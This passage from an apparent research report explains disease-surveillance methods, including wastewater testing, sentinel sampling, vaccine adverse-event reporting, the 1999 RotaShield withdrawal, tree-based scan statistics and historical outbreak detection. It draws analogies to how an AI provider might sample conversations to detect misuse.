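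Testing the general population at random had a slightly better chance of detecting the virus, at 77%, but it took more than ten million tests a month. Urgent care found over 15 times as many cases per test as random testing did. Hospitals and intensive care units each had less than a 15% chance of detecting the virus. No setting found more than 3% of the cases, so a system can have a good chance of discovering that a new virus exists and still miss nearly everyone who has it. These figures come from a model and depend on the virus being about as severe as seasonal influenza.

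### What wastewater sampling finds

Wastewater sampling can detect a virus even if no infected person sees a doctor, because infected people shed traces of it into the sewers. One sample can cover thousands or millions of people. Agencies can sample at a treatment plant that serves a whole city or from a pipe that serves a single building.

Adams, Kirby and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Mpox Cases Through Wastewater Surveillance*, compared 3,492 samples from 26 US counties with reported cases of mpox, a viral disease that causes skin lesions. In weeks when at least one person in a county was shedding the virus, sampling detected it 32% of the time. This rose to 49% with five or more people shedding and 77% with 15 or more. Few weeks had 15 or more, and the 77% estimate could plausibly be from 50% to 93%. When sampling detected the virus, reported cases confirmed that someone in the county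 was shedding it 62% of the time (the positive predictive value). Some of the apparent false alarms may have been real infections in commuters or in people whose illness went unreported.

Mpox is unusually easy to detect in wastewater because patients shed a lot of virus and it survives well outside the body. For COVID-19, Adams and colleagues cite an estimate that a community needs about eight cases per 100,000 people (80 in a city of a million) for an even chance of detection, and 38 per 100,000 (380 in the same city) for near certainty. *Direct wastewater extraction as a simple and effective method for SARS-CoV-2 surveillance* put the minimum at about five per 100,000.

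The evidence that wastewater gives early warning is mixed. The same COVID-19 study found no definite lead over reported cases. *High Sensitivity and Specificity of Dormitory-Level Wastewater Surveillance for COVID-19* describes twice-weekly wastewater testing at 16 residential locations at Syracuse University in 2020. Sensitivity was 95% for cases diagnosed on the day of the sample and 73% with a lead time of seven days. The positive predictive value was only 20% on the same day and 50% with the longer lead. Dormitories are also much easier to monitor than cities, because there are few people to dilute the signal.

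Wastewater can show how far a disease has spread when few patients have recognizable symptoms. In 2022 doctors in New York State first learned of a polio outbreak when a young adult came to hospital with paralysis. Only about one in 2,000 infections among unvaccinated people causes paralysis, so many more people had probably caught the virus. *Non-detection of emerging and re-emerging pathogens in wastewater surveillance* reports that wastewater tests then found the virus in several communities, although no one else had developed paralysis by October 2024.

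Standard wastewater tests, like misuse classifiers, find only what they were designed to find. *Comparison of metagenomic and targeted methods for sequencing human pathogenic viruses* explains that they require prior knowledge of the virus's genome. The alternative is to sequence all the genetic material in a sample, which is closer to open-ended search, but in that study it wasn't sensitive enough to track human viruses. *Sequencing the wastewater virome*, a review, describes one reason. Most of the genetic material in sewage comes from bacteria, and in one study, fewer than 0.6% of sequences could be assigned to viruses even after filtering. Most of the viruses that researchers can detect infect bacteria or plants.

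### Representative sites and high-risk sites

An agency that wants to know how common a disease is needs sites whose patients resemble the whole population. If it mainly wants to catch something rare, it can do better by testing where cases are most likely. In an invented example, a new infection affects one person in 100,000 overall but one in 1,000 among poultry workers. Testing 3,000 people at random gives about a 3% chance of finding a case, compared with 95% for testing 3,000 poultry workers. The agency would have to test about 300,000 people at random to match that.

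The agency can't use the poultry workers' test results to estimate how common the infection is in the whole population. It would expect to find three cases among the 3,000 workers, and applying that rate to everyone would overestimate the total a hundredfold. A rise in cases could also mean only that the agency had become better at choosing whom to test.

High-risk sampling also requires an agency to guess where a new threat will turn up, because it has to choose its sites before it knows how severe the threat will be. In the model by Morris and colleagues, sampling in intensive care units had a 2% chance of finding a new influenza virus if 100 people had it and it was as mild as seasonal influenza. The chance was close to 100% if the virus was as severe as H5N1 bird flu has been in recent human cases.

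US laboratories therefore do both. APHL's *US 2025-26 Influenza Season Surveillance Guidance* keeps the broad 1-in-700 target and also recommends identifying the influenza A subtype in all severely ill patients, particularly those with a relevant exposure. If there are too many patients to test, it prioritizes the most critical, such as those in intensive care.

### What finding nothing can prove

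Finding no cases in a sample puts an upper limit on how common they can be. If the true share is p, the chance of seeing none in n random samples is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that is still reasonably compatible with seeing nothing. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−np), and e^(−3) is about 0.05, so np must be about 3:

95% upper limit on p ≈ 3/n

If a provider examines 250,000 random conversations and finds no cases of some misuse, the upper limit on its rate is 3/250,000, or 1.2 per 100,000. If the sample came from 100 million conversations, there could still be 1,200 cases among them.

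This assumes that the search recognizes every case in the sample. If it recognizes only one in five, the limit is five times as high, at 6 per 100,000, or 6,000 conversations. For novel misuse, nobody knows what fraction the search would recognize, so the true limit is unknown. Clinics that report zero cases pose a similar problem. CDC cites an evaluation from the polio campaign in the Americas, which suggested that local staff in one country were reporting no cases of paralysis without looking for any.

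The limit also applies only to conversations that the provider could have sampled. In spring 2026 Anthropic ran three studies for outside researchers, each using a random sample of about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) states that the samples came from individual users on free and paid plans, and excluded customers on business plans and those who connect their own software to the model. Finding no cases in those samples would therefore have provided no evidence about misuse by the excluded customers.

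### A worked example for an AI provider

Suppose a provider handles 100 million conversations in some period and takes a random sample of 250,000, or one in 400. A group of fraudsters has used the model in 2,000 of the conversations. The sample should contain about five of the fraudsters' conversations, and the chance that it contains none is (1 − 1/400)^2,000, or 0.7%.

A sample can include a campaign's conversations without anyone seeing them, because Anthropic Insights hides small groups of conversations to protect users' privacy. Anthropic doesn't give the minimum group size in the appendix, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how attackers might extract private information from the tool, gives 50 conversations as an example. With that minimum, a group of five would never appear. The table shows the chances for campaigns of different sizes, assuming that the tool puts all of a campaign's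 conversations into one group with no others.

| Conversations in the campaign | Expected number in the sample | Chance that the sample contains at least one | Chance that it contains at least 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5 | 39% | practically zero |
| 2,000 | 5 | 99.3% | practically zero |
| 15,000 | 37.5 | over 99.9% | 3% |
| 20,000 | 50 | over 99.9% | 52% |
| 25,000 | 62.5 | over 99.9% | 95% |

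A campaign therefore needs about 20,000 conversations for an even chance of appearing, ten times the size of the campaign that was almost certain to be in the sample. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially in future studies, and a minimum of 200 would raise that figure to about 80,000. The tool also requires a minimum number of accounts, so a campaign run from a handful of accounts might never appear as its own group, however many conversations it had.

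The assumption about grouping could be wrong in two ways. The tool might split the campaign into several groups, each too small to appear. Or it might put five fraudulent letters in a large group of ordinary business letters. That group would appear, but its description wouldn't mention fraud.

With a larger sample of 2.5 million conversations, the campaign of 2,000 would have about an even chance of reaching the minimum of 50. If the tool examined all 100 million, any campaign of at least 50 conversations would reach the minimum. The sample has to grow with total use, for the same reason that laboratories test more specimens at the peak of the influenza season. If use grew to a billion conversations and the sample stayed at 250,000, the sample would have only a 39% chance of containing even one of the campaign's 2,000 conversations.

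Detection also depends on whether the provider samples conversations or accounts. Suppose it picked one account in 400 and examined everything those accounts did. If the fraudsters used a single account, the chance of picking it would be 0.25%. If they spread their work over 200 accounts, the chance of picking at least one would be 39%. Sampling conversations is much more likely to catch some part of the campaign, but the analyst sees only scattered pieces. Although sampling accounts usually misses the campaign, an analyst who does get one of the fraudsters' accounts sees everything it did and may recognize its purpose much more easily.

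### Sentinel designs that a provider could use

Anthropic has documented its use of some of these designs. Its three studies used random samples to examine how people work with Claude, how they feel while using it and how much time it saves them. Any misuse they found was therefore incidental, but Anthropic says it routinely passes such findings to its Safeguards team in aggregate form. For the study of time savings, it sampled users of its coding tool who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models. It chose a period that included a model release so that researchers could compare usage before and after. Tamkin and colleagues also describe using their tool to watch for unknown problems around launches and major world events.

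The other designs here are inferences from public health, though providers may already use some of them without saying so. A provider could sample new accounts more heavily, because people whose accounts it has closed may come back with new ones. It could also sample more heavily from use of a newly released feature, because nobody has had time to describe how people misuse it, or from subjects where misuse would do the most damage, such as biology and computer security. Before an election, it could sample a larger share of conversations about candidates and voting.

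Sampling new accounts more heavily might find more of the 2,000 fraudulent conversations among the 100 million. Suppose that new accounts produce five million of all the conversations but 1,200 of the fraudulent ones, and that the provider takes half its sample of 250,000 from new accounts and half from all the others. It would expect to draw 30 fraudulent conversations from the new accounts and one from the rest, or 31 instead of five. If the provider guessed wrong and the fraudsters used only old accounts, it would expect two or three instead of five. It would still have a 93% chance of drawing at least one, so a wrong guess would do little harm in this example.

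A provider has an advantage over a network of clinics because it knows exactly what share of each group it sampled, one in 40 for new accounts and one in 760 for the others. A clinic doesn't know what share of the area's patients it sees. The provider can estimate the total by multiplying the cases it recognizes among new accounts by 40 and those among the others by 760. This lets it concentrate on risky groups and still estimate an overall rate, as long as it also samples the groups it considers safe.

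Monitoring only users who consent would be the least intrusive design, but it is poorly suited to detecting deliberate misuse, because someone running a fraud has good reason to refuse. Iowa's volunteer clinics, by contrast, had no reason to hide influenza.

Misusers can also avoid any group they know the provider is watching. If new accounts attract attention, fraudsters can buy or steal old ones. The only way to avoid a random sample is to use the model less, which is a good reason for a provider to keep sampling at random even if heavier sampling of risky groups finds more misuse.

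## How do drug and vaccine regulators look for harms they did not predict?

Drug and vaccine regulators usually look for unexpected side effects in two stages. They first collect voluntary reports of illness after a drug or vaccine and look for pairings of product and illness that are reported unusually often. They then test each suspected link in the health records of millions of people. Voluntary reports can describe any problem, but to calculate how often it occurs, researchers need the records, which show how many people received the product and how many of them fell ill. Researchers usually have to decide which illnesses to look for in the records, though newer statistical methods partly remove that limit by searching thousands of diagnoses at once.

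### Voluntary reports

Clinical trials are often too small to reveal rare side effects. If a vaccine harms one person in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that a trial giving it to 10,000 people will include no cases. So regulators depend on what people report once the product is in general use. In the United States, vaccine reports go to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which CDC runs with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Doctors, patients and families can report, and manufacturers must pass on any report they receive. The equivalent for drugs was the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System, which the FDA began replacing in March 2026 with a single system that also displays VAERS data.

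VAERS accepts every report without a check on whether the vaccine caused the illness. Many reports describe coincidences, because some people would have fallen ill at that time even without the vaccine.

Most side effects of drugs go unreported. Hazell and Shakir, in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had compared voluntary reports with a more intensive search. The median share of side effects that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. Among studies of one serious reaction to one drug, the median was still 85%. Reporting of severe reactions also varies widely by place. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, Canada's reporting program received reports of 4% of 674 episodes of a life-threatening skin reaction, while staff at one Australian center reported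 71.6% of their severe skin reactions.

*The reporting sensitivity of the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS)* (Miller, McNeil and colleagues, 2020) estimates the share of cases reported to VAERS by dividing the rate of reports by the rate of cases in health records. After the 2009 pandemic influenza vaccine, VAERS had 86 confirmed reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, from 64.6 million doses, or 1.33 per million. Health records showed nine cases in 1.48 million doses, or 6.08 per million, so about 22% of cases were reported to VAERS. The same calculation gives 15% for civilian men aged 17 to 44 and 55% for men of that age in the US military, which has its own policy on reporting to VAERS. These percentages are rough because they all depend on those nine cases.

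Publicity may affect reporting just as much. VAERS received reports of 13% to 27% of cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, after six ordinary vaccines, but 76% after the 2009 pandemic vaccine, when officials were urging doctors to report. Someone who looked only at reports could have concluded that the pandemic vaccine was several times as dangerous as it was.

The US health department's latest plan could have a similar effect. It would pay doctors who report suspected vaccine injuries, as Alvarado reported in *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (2026). In CIDRAP's *HHS says it wants better evidence on vaccine injuries*, the physician Jake Scott objects that this would increase the number of recorded injuries whether or not real injuries rose. Payment would probably distort comparisons with earlier years the most. If it raised reporting equally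 for every vaccine, analysts could still compare one vaccine with another.

### Finding a signal in the reports

VAERS doesn't record how many people received each vaccine, so analysts compare reports with other reports. Disproportionality analysis checks whether an illness makes up a larger share of the reports for one product than of the reports for other products. Here is an example with invented numbers:

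| | Reports of the illness | Reports of anything else | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine X | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other vaccines | 100 | 49,900 | 50,000 |

The illness accounts for 2% of reports about vaccine X (20 of 1,000) and 0.2% of reports about other vaccines (100 of 50,000). The proportional reporting ratio is 2% / 0.2% = 10, which would be a signal worth investigating.

Under-reporting doesn't change this ratio if it affects everything equally. If people reported twice as much, every number in the table would double and the ratio would still be 10. But if a news story led doctors to report this particular illness after vaccine X, the ratio would rise even if the vaccine were harmless. The ratio can also fall without the vaccine being any safer. Another 1,000 reports of sore arms after vaccine X, for example, would cut it to 5.

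Small numbers of reports can also make the ratio misleading. If vaccine X had only 50 reports and one described the illness, the ratio would again be 10, based on a single patient. Analysts often use empirical Bayes methods, which pull such ratios toward 1 until more reports arrive.

Nobody has a good way to test how well these methods find new harms. *Safety Surveillance of Pneumococcal Vaccine Using Three Algorithms* compared three methods by checking their signals against the side effects listed on product labels. This test measures how well a method rediscovers known side effects, but it would count a real side effect missing from the label as a false alarm. An AI provider that tested its search only on known kinds of misuse would have the same problem.

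### The rotavirus vaccine, 1998–1999

The FDA licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in infants, on August 31, 1998. In trials, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants and one of 4,633 unvaccinated infants had developed intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one part of the bowel folds into another. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but the label mentioned the condition and CDC's vaccine advisers asked for monitoring. Officials therefore knew what to look for, which makes this an easier case than a harm nobody had imagined.

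VAERS received ten reports of intussusception after RotaShield between December 18, 1998 and June 2, 1999, compared with four for all other vaccines in the previous eight years. Most of the infants had fallen ill within a week of a dose, usually the first, which made coincidence less likely. CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* describes how the agency then requested data from Kaiser Permanente, a health system in Northern California, and began two larger studies. CDC alerted its advisers on June 17, about seven months after the first of the infants fell ill.

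By early July VAERS had 15 reports, which was not obviously too many. CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine* estimated how many cases would have occurred by chance. Before the vaccine, New York hospitals had admitted 51 infants with intussusception per 100,000 each year. Doctors had given about 1.5 million doses of RotaShield, and one week of observation after each dose comes to 1.5 million / 52, or about 28,800 years in total:

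28,800 × 51/100,000 ≈ 15 expected cases

Only 11 VAERS reports fitted this calculation, fewer than expected by chance. But CDC knew that doctors reported only some cases. If they had reported half, the true number would have been about 22.

The first checks of health records suggested a link, but the evidence was weak. At Kaiser, the age-adjusted rate in the week after a dose was 5.7 times the rate among unvaccinated infants, but only one infant had fallen ill in that week, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 50. Minnesota's health department found 18 cases, five of them in vaccinated infants, and its rate for the week after a dose was close to Kaiser's.

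On July 16, without waiting for statistical significance, CDC recommended postponing the vaccine until November, and the manufacturer stopped distributing it. The three sources of data gave consistent results, and CDC expected more data within months. Rotavirus season was also four to six months away in most of the country, so a pause would do little harm.

The larger studies confirmed the danger. *Intussusception among infants given an oral rotavirus vaccine* reports that 17.2% of 429 infants with intussusception had received RotaShield, compared with 12.8% of 1,763 infants without it. The risk was concentrated three to seven days after the first dose, when vaccinated infants were 37 times as likely as unvaccinated ones to develop intussusception. The other study followed 463,277 children and put the figure at 30 times. Together the studies suggested one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000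 vaccinated infants. The manufacturer withdrew RotaShield in October 1999, and CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* records that the agency's advisers stopped recommending it on October 22.

By the end of the year, VAERS had 112 reports of infants who had fallen ill before mid-August. Most of the 97 additional infants had probably fallen ill before the July announcement, but nobody had reported their cases by then. A capture-recapture study later estimated that VAERS had received 47% of cases, though its share in early July was probably much lower. Those early reports were still enough to prompt the studies that settled the question.

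### Testing a suspicion in health records

More than 500,000 infants had received RotaShield by the time CDC intervened, and US agencies wanted a faster way to check suspected harms. CDC already had the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration with healthcare organizations that began in 1990. CDC's *About the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD)* now lists 13 member sites. The system connects vaccination records to later diagnoses, so researchers know how many people received a vaccine and can compare them with people who didn't.

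In 2003 researchers ran old records from the Vaccine Safety Datalink through a trial system week by week, to see what it would have shown at the time. In 2005 the Datalink began doing this with new data. Vaccine Safety Datalink's *Rapid Cycle Analysis* describes a system that covered 8.8 million people, nearly 3% of the US population, using data without personal identifiers. Healthcare Innovation's *Vaccine Safety Datalink Relies on EHR Data From Integrated Health Systems* reports that in 2008 this approach revealed an increase in fever seizures among toddlers who had received a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox.

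Testing every week makes a false alarm more likely. If a single test of a harmless vaccine has a 5% chance of a false alarm, repeating it 50 times as data accumulate raises the chance of at least one to about 32%. (It would be 92% if each test used completely new data.) Researchers can keep the chance of any false alarm over the whole planned period at 5% by setting a higher threshold of evidence for each test. A real harm then needs more cases to cross the threshold, so they may detect it a little later than they would with an uncorrected test.

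The FDA's Sentinel system covers drugs as well as vaccines and leaves the records with the insurers and health systems that hold them. These organizations convert their data to a common format. The FDA then sends each one the same program, which might count how many infants received a certain diagnosis within three weeks of a vaccination. Each organization runs the program on its own computers and returns mainly totals. By contrast, Seitz and Tahir's *RFK Jr. Seeks To Peek at Americans' Medical Records for Clues* (2026) reports that the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., wants to collect the health data of millions of Americans. According to the article, he would do this through state organizations that help hospitals share records.

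The FDA used an early version of Sentinel to study two later rotavirus vaccines. According to the Sentinel Initiative, trials with more than 60,000 infants were large enough to detect a risk like RotaShield's and found none, but studies abroad then found an increased risk of intussusception. For *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* (2014), researchers searched three health plans' data for codes that suggested intussusception, then reviewed medical records to see which cases were real. Reading records is slow, so it makes sense to use the codes to narrow the search first.

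Medical records can also show that a suspected harm is unlikely. VAERS data once suggested that one of two hepatitis B vaccines might be causing more serious illness in children than the other. Researchers using the Datalink found no significant difference in hospital stays or emergency visits, and concluded that a real difference was unlikely.

### Searching thousands of diagnoses at once

Unlike the tests described so far, a tree-based scan statistic doesn't need anyone to name a suspected side effect. It relies on medical coding systems, which arrange diagnoses in a tree, with broad categories that branch into narrower ones. Intussusception, for example, is a leaf on the branch for bowel obstructions, which is part of a larger branch for digestive diseases. The method compares the observed and expected numbers of cases at every leaf and branch.

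In one common version, a diagnosis or branch with c observed cases and u expected cases gets this score whenever c is larger than u:

score = c × ln(c/u) − (c − u)

Suppose a vaccine raises the risk of five related bowel disorders, and each has six cases where three were expected (the numbers are invented). Each disorder scores 6 × ln(2) − 3, or about 1.2, which is unremarkable. The branch containing all five has 30 cases where 15 were expected, and scores 30 × ln(2) − 15, or about 5.8. Searching branches as well as leaves can therefore find a harm that doctors have recorded under several names.

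With 5,000 diagnoses, separate tests at the 5% level would produce about 250 false alarms. To avoid this, the scan uses a computer to simulate, say, 9,999 data sets in which the vaccine has no effect and cases vary only by chance. It scans the whole tree in each data set and records the highest score. If the real result scores 5.8 and 120 of the simulated highest scores are at least that high, its p-value is (120 + 1) / (9,999 + 1), or about 1.2%. This means that a harmless vaccine would produce a score that high somewhere in the tree only about 1.2% of the time. Researchers who accept only signals with p-values below 5% therefore have at most a 5% chance of any false alarm in the whole search, provided the simulations reproduce ordinary variation correctly.

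A tree-temporal scan also tests many periods after vaccination. This could help detect a side effect like RotaShield's, which was hard to see overall but obvious within a particular week. *Active surveillance for adverse events of influenza vaccine safety* used such a scan on elderly cancer patients. It compared different periods for the same vaccinated people, so lasting differences between patients, such as sex or a chronic illness, couldn't explain a signal.

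The correction for multiple tests protects only against false signals that arise by chance. The temporal scan also assumes that, without a side effect, cases would be spread evenly over the period. People get influenza vaccines in autumn, and if winter infections then become more common, the scan may flag an illness that the vaccine did not cause, so researchers still have to investigate each signal.

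These scans are now an established research tool. *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance* reviewed 44 studies, of which 10 applied the method to drug safety and 16 to vaccine safety. In *Tree‐temporal scan statistics for safety signal detection in vaccine clinical trials*, Haguinet, Tibaldi and colleagues (2024) tested three versions of the scan on data from two large trials and on simulated data.

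The method can find an unexpected link between a vaccine and a known diagnosis, but it can't identify a new diagnosis. A completely new illness would appear in the data only if doctors recorded it under existing codes, such as fever or an unspecified nerve disorder. This is an important limitation for detecting novel misuse, which often has no existing category.

### What an AI provider could use

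Comparing reports of harm with the amount of use carries over well to AI, because a provider can count the conversations and accounts on its own platform. These counts would help show whether a rise in complaints about fraudulent letters reflects growing use or a new scheme. Mileage figures serve the same purpose for self-driving cars. Stein and colleagues argue for linking incident reports to usage data in this way, and cite the FDA, which combines doctors' observations with monitoring of whole populations.

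Outsiders can't do this without the provider's help. Dai and colleagues describe an analysis of Reddit posts that found substantially more accounts of using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Researchers could have spotted the trend almost as it happened, but without usage data they couldn't say how common such use was or whether the new model had caused it.

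An AI provider could also confirm suspected misuse in stages, as regulators do with suspected harms. It could treat a tip or an odd group of conversations as a signal, write down criteria for similar cases, count them in its logs and have staff read a sample. It could act before it is certain, as CDC did in July 1999, if the action is easy to reverse. For example, temporarily limiting a new feature would be easier to justify on weak evidence than closing hundreds of accounts. The provider could also test a new search method on old logs, as the Datalink's researchers did with old health records, to see how early the method would have detected a scheme it now knows about.

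Several AI providers could copy Sentinel's design by running the same query on their own logs and sharing only the totals. This might reveal a scheme spread thinly across competing platforms. The providers would first need a common data format and an agreed description of what to count.

A tree-based scan would be harder to adapt. A provider could arrange uses of its model in a tree and test whether any branch was unusually common among new accounts or after a product launch. But if the categories came from clustering, they would change with each new batch of conversations and so have no history. The provider could sort older conversations into the new categories to calculate an expected number for each. It also shouldn't test a category on the same conversations it used to create it, because clustering picks out whatever happens to be concentrated in that batch. It could form the categories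 from half of the data and test them on the other half.

The simulations would also have to account for heavy users. One person can hold 500 similar conversations in a week, which would look like a striking cluster if the simulations treated them as independent events. Counting accounts instead of conversations would fix that, but it would make it harder to detect a large campaign run from a few accounts.

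AI misuse has no equivalent of medicine's stable diagnostic codes. CDC could use New York's hospital data from 1991 to 1997 to calculate an expected rate for 1999 because intussusception meant the same thing throughout. People find new uses for AI models every few months, and a sudden rise in some activity often comes from a popular new feature. Most signals from such a scan would probably be real changes in behavior that have nothing to do with misuse, so the statistical guarantee against chance findings would save reviewers less work than it does in medicine.

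Patients also don't try to defeat the analysis. A fraudster who suspects that the provider tests for weekly increases can increase activity slowly, or disguise the work as several unrelated tasks so that it falls on different branches. A provider can estimate its false-alarm rate from ordinary use, but it can't assume that a search that would have caught last year's scheme is as likely to catch the next one.

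## How were past outbreaks first detected?

Most new diseases in the historical record were first detected because someone noticed a few odd cases and told a person who could investigate. Statistical alarms track large outbreaks of familiar illnesses well but have rarely been the first to detect anything new. This comparison is somewhat biased against the alarms, because health departments had few of them before 2001 and doctors have missed some outbreaks that were visible in other data.

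### Six outbreaks

By the spring of 1981, doctors at three Los Angeles hospitals had treated five young men for Pneumocystis pneumonia, an infection that US doctors almost never saw except in people with severely weakened immune systems. The men didn't know one another. *Pneumocystis Pneumonia* (Gottlieb, Schanker and colleagues, 1981), a short report that CDC published on June 5, described the cases. It was the first published account of AIDS and, according to *First Report of AIDS* (2001), prompted doctors in New York, San Francisco and other cities to report their own cases.

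CDC had another clue in the requests it received for pentamidine, a drug for Pneumocystis pneumonia. The drug was not yet licensed, and American doctors could get it only from CDC. The employee who handled the requests noticed that doctors in New York wanted it for similar patients, and told the agency's specialists in parasitic diseases. James Curran, who led CDC's first AIDS task force, recalled in a 1996 note to *Pneumocystis Pneumonia* that these specialists were already concerned when the Los Angeles report arrived. Each doctor saw only a few patients, but the employee saw requests from the whole country, much as an AI provider can see activity across its own platform.

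In August 1999, several New York City residents went to hospital with unexplained encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain, and some became paralyzed. *Planning against Biological Terrorism* (Ashford, Kaiser and colleagues, 2003) reports that health officials identified the problem 14 days after the first patient fell ill and contacted CDC six days later. Officials first attributed the illness to St. Louis encephalitis virus. But crows were also dying around the city, and tests on birds and people eventually pointed to West Nile virus, a related virus that nobody had found in the Americas before.

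The anthrax attacks of 2001 came to light through a single patient. Larry Bush, an infectious-disease doctor in Florida, promptly alerted the county health director. Officials confirmed the case on October 4, according to Perkins, Popovic and Yeskey (2002) in *Public Health in the Time of Bioterrorism*. It was the first US case of inhalational anthrax in more than 25 years. Two days after the confirmation, investigators found spores at the patient's workplace. Someone had sent anthrax through the mail, and Hughes and Gerberding (2002), in *Anthrax Bioterrorism*, report a final total of 22 cases and five deaths.

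In 1993, the parasite Cryptosporidium entered Milwaukee's water supply and made an estimated 400,000 people ill. The first clues were widespread absenteeism and a jump in sales of diarrhea medicine. *Three Years of Emergency Department Gastrointestinal Syndromic Surveillance in New York City* lists several reasons why the usual reporting failed. Doctors didn't have to report the disease, most patients never saw a doctor, and those who did rarely got the right test.

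News of SARS reached the outside world partly as a rumor. On February 10, 2003, ProMED, an email service for reporting outbreaks, published a question from an American doctor. The doctor's acquaintance had heard in an online chat room that people were dying in Guangzhou, in southern China, and that hospitals there had closed. The first known patient had fallen ill nearly three months earlier.

The slowest of the six to be detected was an outbreak of Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola, in Angola. Hospital staff raised concerns about an unusual severe illness in October 2004, and an officer from the polio program investigated in November. CDC tested blood samples and found no hemorrhagic fever virus. The outbreak got worse in March 2005, and new samples confirmed Marburg on March 21. Investigators later traced 102 cases back as far as October 2003 (Bruckner and Checchi, 2011, *Detection of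 infectious disease outbreaks in twenty-two fragile states, 2000-2010*).

| Outbreak | First clue | Time until somebody recognized a problem |
|---|---|---|
| AIDS, United States, 1981 | Doctors' case reports and unusual drug requests | About seven months after treatment of the five men began; HIV had been spreading for years |
| Cryptosporidiosis, Milwaukee, 1993 | Absenteeism and sales of diarrhea medicine | About two weeks after the water became contaminated |
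| West Nile virus, New York, 1999 | A cluster of unexplained encephalitis | 14 days |
| Anthrax, Florida, 2001 | One doctor's suspicion | Two days after the patient reached hospital |
| SARS, China, 2002–03 | Local reports and rumors | Nearly three months until the ProMED post |
| Marburg virus, Angola, 2004–05 | Hospital staff's concerns | About 12 months, and another five to confirm the virus |

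Detecting an outbreak can be much easier than recognizing that someone caused it on purpose. In 1984, salmonella from restaurant salad bars sickened 751 people in Oregon. Officials identified the outbreak within six days but didn't at first think it was deliberate. Investigators later found a matching strain in a laboratory at a religious group's commune.

### Do people find new diseases more often than alarms do?

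Six famous outbreaks can't settle how outbreaks are usually detected, since authors tend to retell the stories in which an astute doctor makes the discovery. But larger collections show a similar pattern. Ashford and colleagues reviewed 1,099 outbreaks that CDC helped investigate around the world from 1988 to 1999. Doctors, other healthcare providers and hospital infection-control staff were the first to report 36.3% of them, and health departments reported another 30.5%, some of which they had probably heard about from doctors. Surveillance systems accounted for 5.0%. Most of these outbreaks involved known diseases, and automated alarms were rare at the time, so the figures show how much health agencies relied on people but not how well alarms would have worked.

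Bruckner and Checchi's review is a better test, because it covers countries that used both surveillance systems and informal reports. They found 35 outbreaks with a clear account of how each was detected. Analysis of routine data revealed ten, health workers reported ten through an official system, and informal reports and rumors revealed the other 15. A United Nations radio operator reported one malaria outbreak in Afghanistan. In Chad, a vaccination officer noticed a measles outbreak while visiting clinics that were already sending in data nobody was analyzing.

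How an outbreak was detected seems to have depended heavily on the type of disease. All ten outbreaks found through data analysis were of well-known illnesses, such as malaria, measles, cholera and meningitis. Health workers or volunteers reported all four outbreaks of Ebola and Marburg virus. This makes sense because counting malaria cases requires an existing category for malaria, while a nurse can report a strange death without knowing the cause. Where such categories existed and staff checked the numbers every week, data analysis could be fast. It detected two malaria outbreaks in about 7 and 11 days, compared with a median of 29 days for all the outbreaks with a known delay.

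There is also evidence against relying on doctors. In the Netherlands in 1999, health authorities detected an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia, 14 days after the first patient entered hospital. By then, hospitals around the country had admitted another 70 patients, according to *ICARES*, which describes a Dutch tool for detecting clusters automatically. A doctor who saw one or two of these patients had little reason to suspect an outbreak, but a daily national count of severe pneumonia cases might have revealed it.

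Some researchers expect statistical alarms to be most useful for new diseases. *Syndromic Surveillance for Local Outbreaks of Lower-Respiratory Infections* argues that doctors and laboratories are more likely to miss uncommon or novel pathogens, and gives SARS as an example. *A Bayesian System to Detect and Track Outbreaks of Influenza-Like Illnesses* points out that a single doctor may not see the significance of an isolated case. These arguments are reasonable, but neither documents an alarm that found a new disease before doctors or laboratories did.

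Whether individual doctors or counts across many patients are better at detecting an outbreak probably depends on how severe and unusual the illness is. One case of inhalational anthrax is so unusual that a good doctor may recognize it immediately. A new virus that causes ordinary coughs wouldn't seem odd to any one doctor, and only a count across many patients could reveal it. *Detecting Emerging Diseases in Farm Animals through Clinical Observations* describes a more deliberate way to use clinicians' observations, in which vets report individual cases that they can't match to any known disease. Such reports of unusual neurological signs in British cattle gave early warning of BSE, or mad cow disease.

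### How a statistical alarm works

New York City's health department began running one of the best-documented syndromic surveillance systems in November 2001, after the September 11 and anthrax attacks. Heffernan, Mostashari and colleagues (2004), in *Syndromic Surveillance in Public Health Practice, New York City*, explain how its citywide alarm worked:

1. Every day, hospitals sent the previous day's emergency department visits, including each patient's age, home zip code and main complaint in a few typed words.
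2. A program searched the complaints for words and abbreviations and assigned each visit to one category. "SOB", for shortness of breath, counted as respiratory.
3. For each syndrome, such as diarrhea, the program compared the ratio of diarrhea visits to other visits over the last one, two and three days with the ratio over a two-week baseline. Using a ratio meant that a busy day didn't set off the alarm by itself.
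4. It gave the most unusual of the three periods a score and, like the vaccine scans, compared this with the scores of 999 simulated data sets.
5. If the real score was in roughly the top 1%, the department treated it as a signal.

As an invented example, suppose the city normally has 200 diarrhea visits a day. Random variation would often move the count up or down by about 14. A day with 260 visits would set off the alarm. A day with 230 probably wouldn't, but three such days in a row would, because 690 visits against an expected 600 is harder to explain by chance. If an outbreak at a restaurant sent 20 extra people to hospital, the count would be 220, which would be indistinguishable from ordinary variation.

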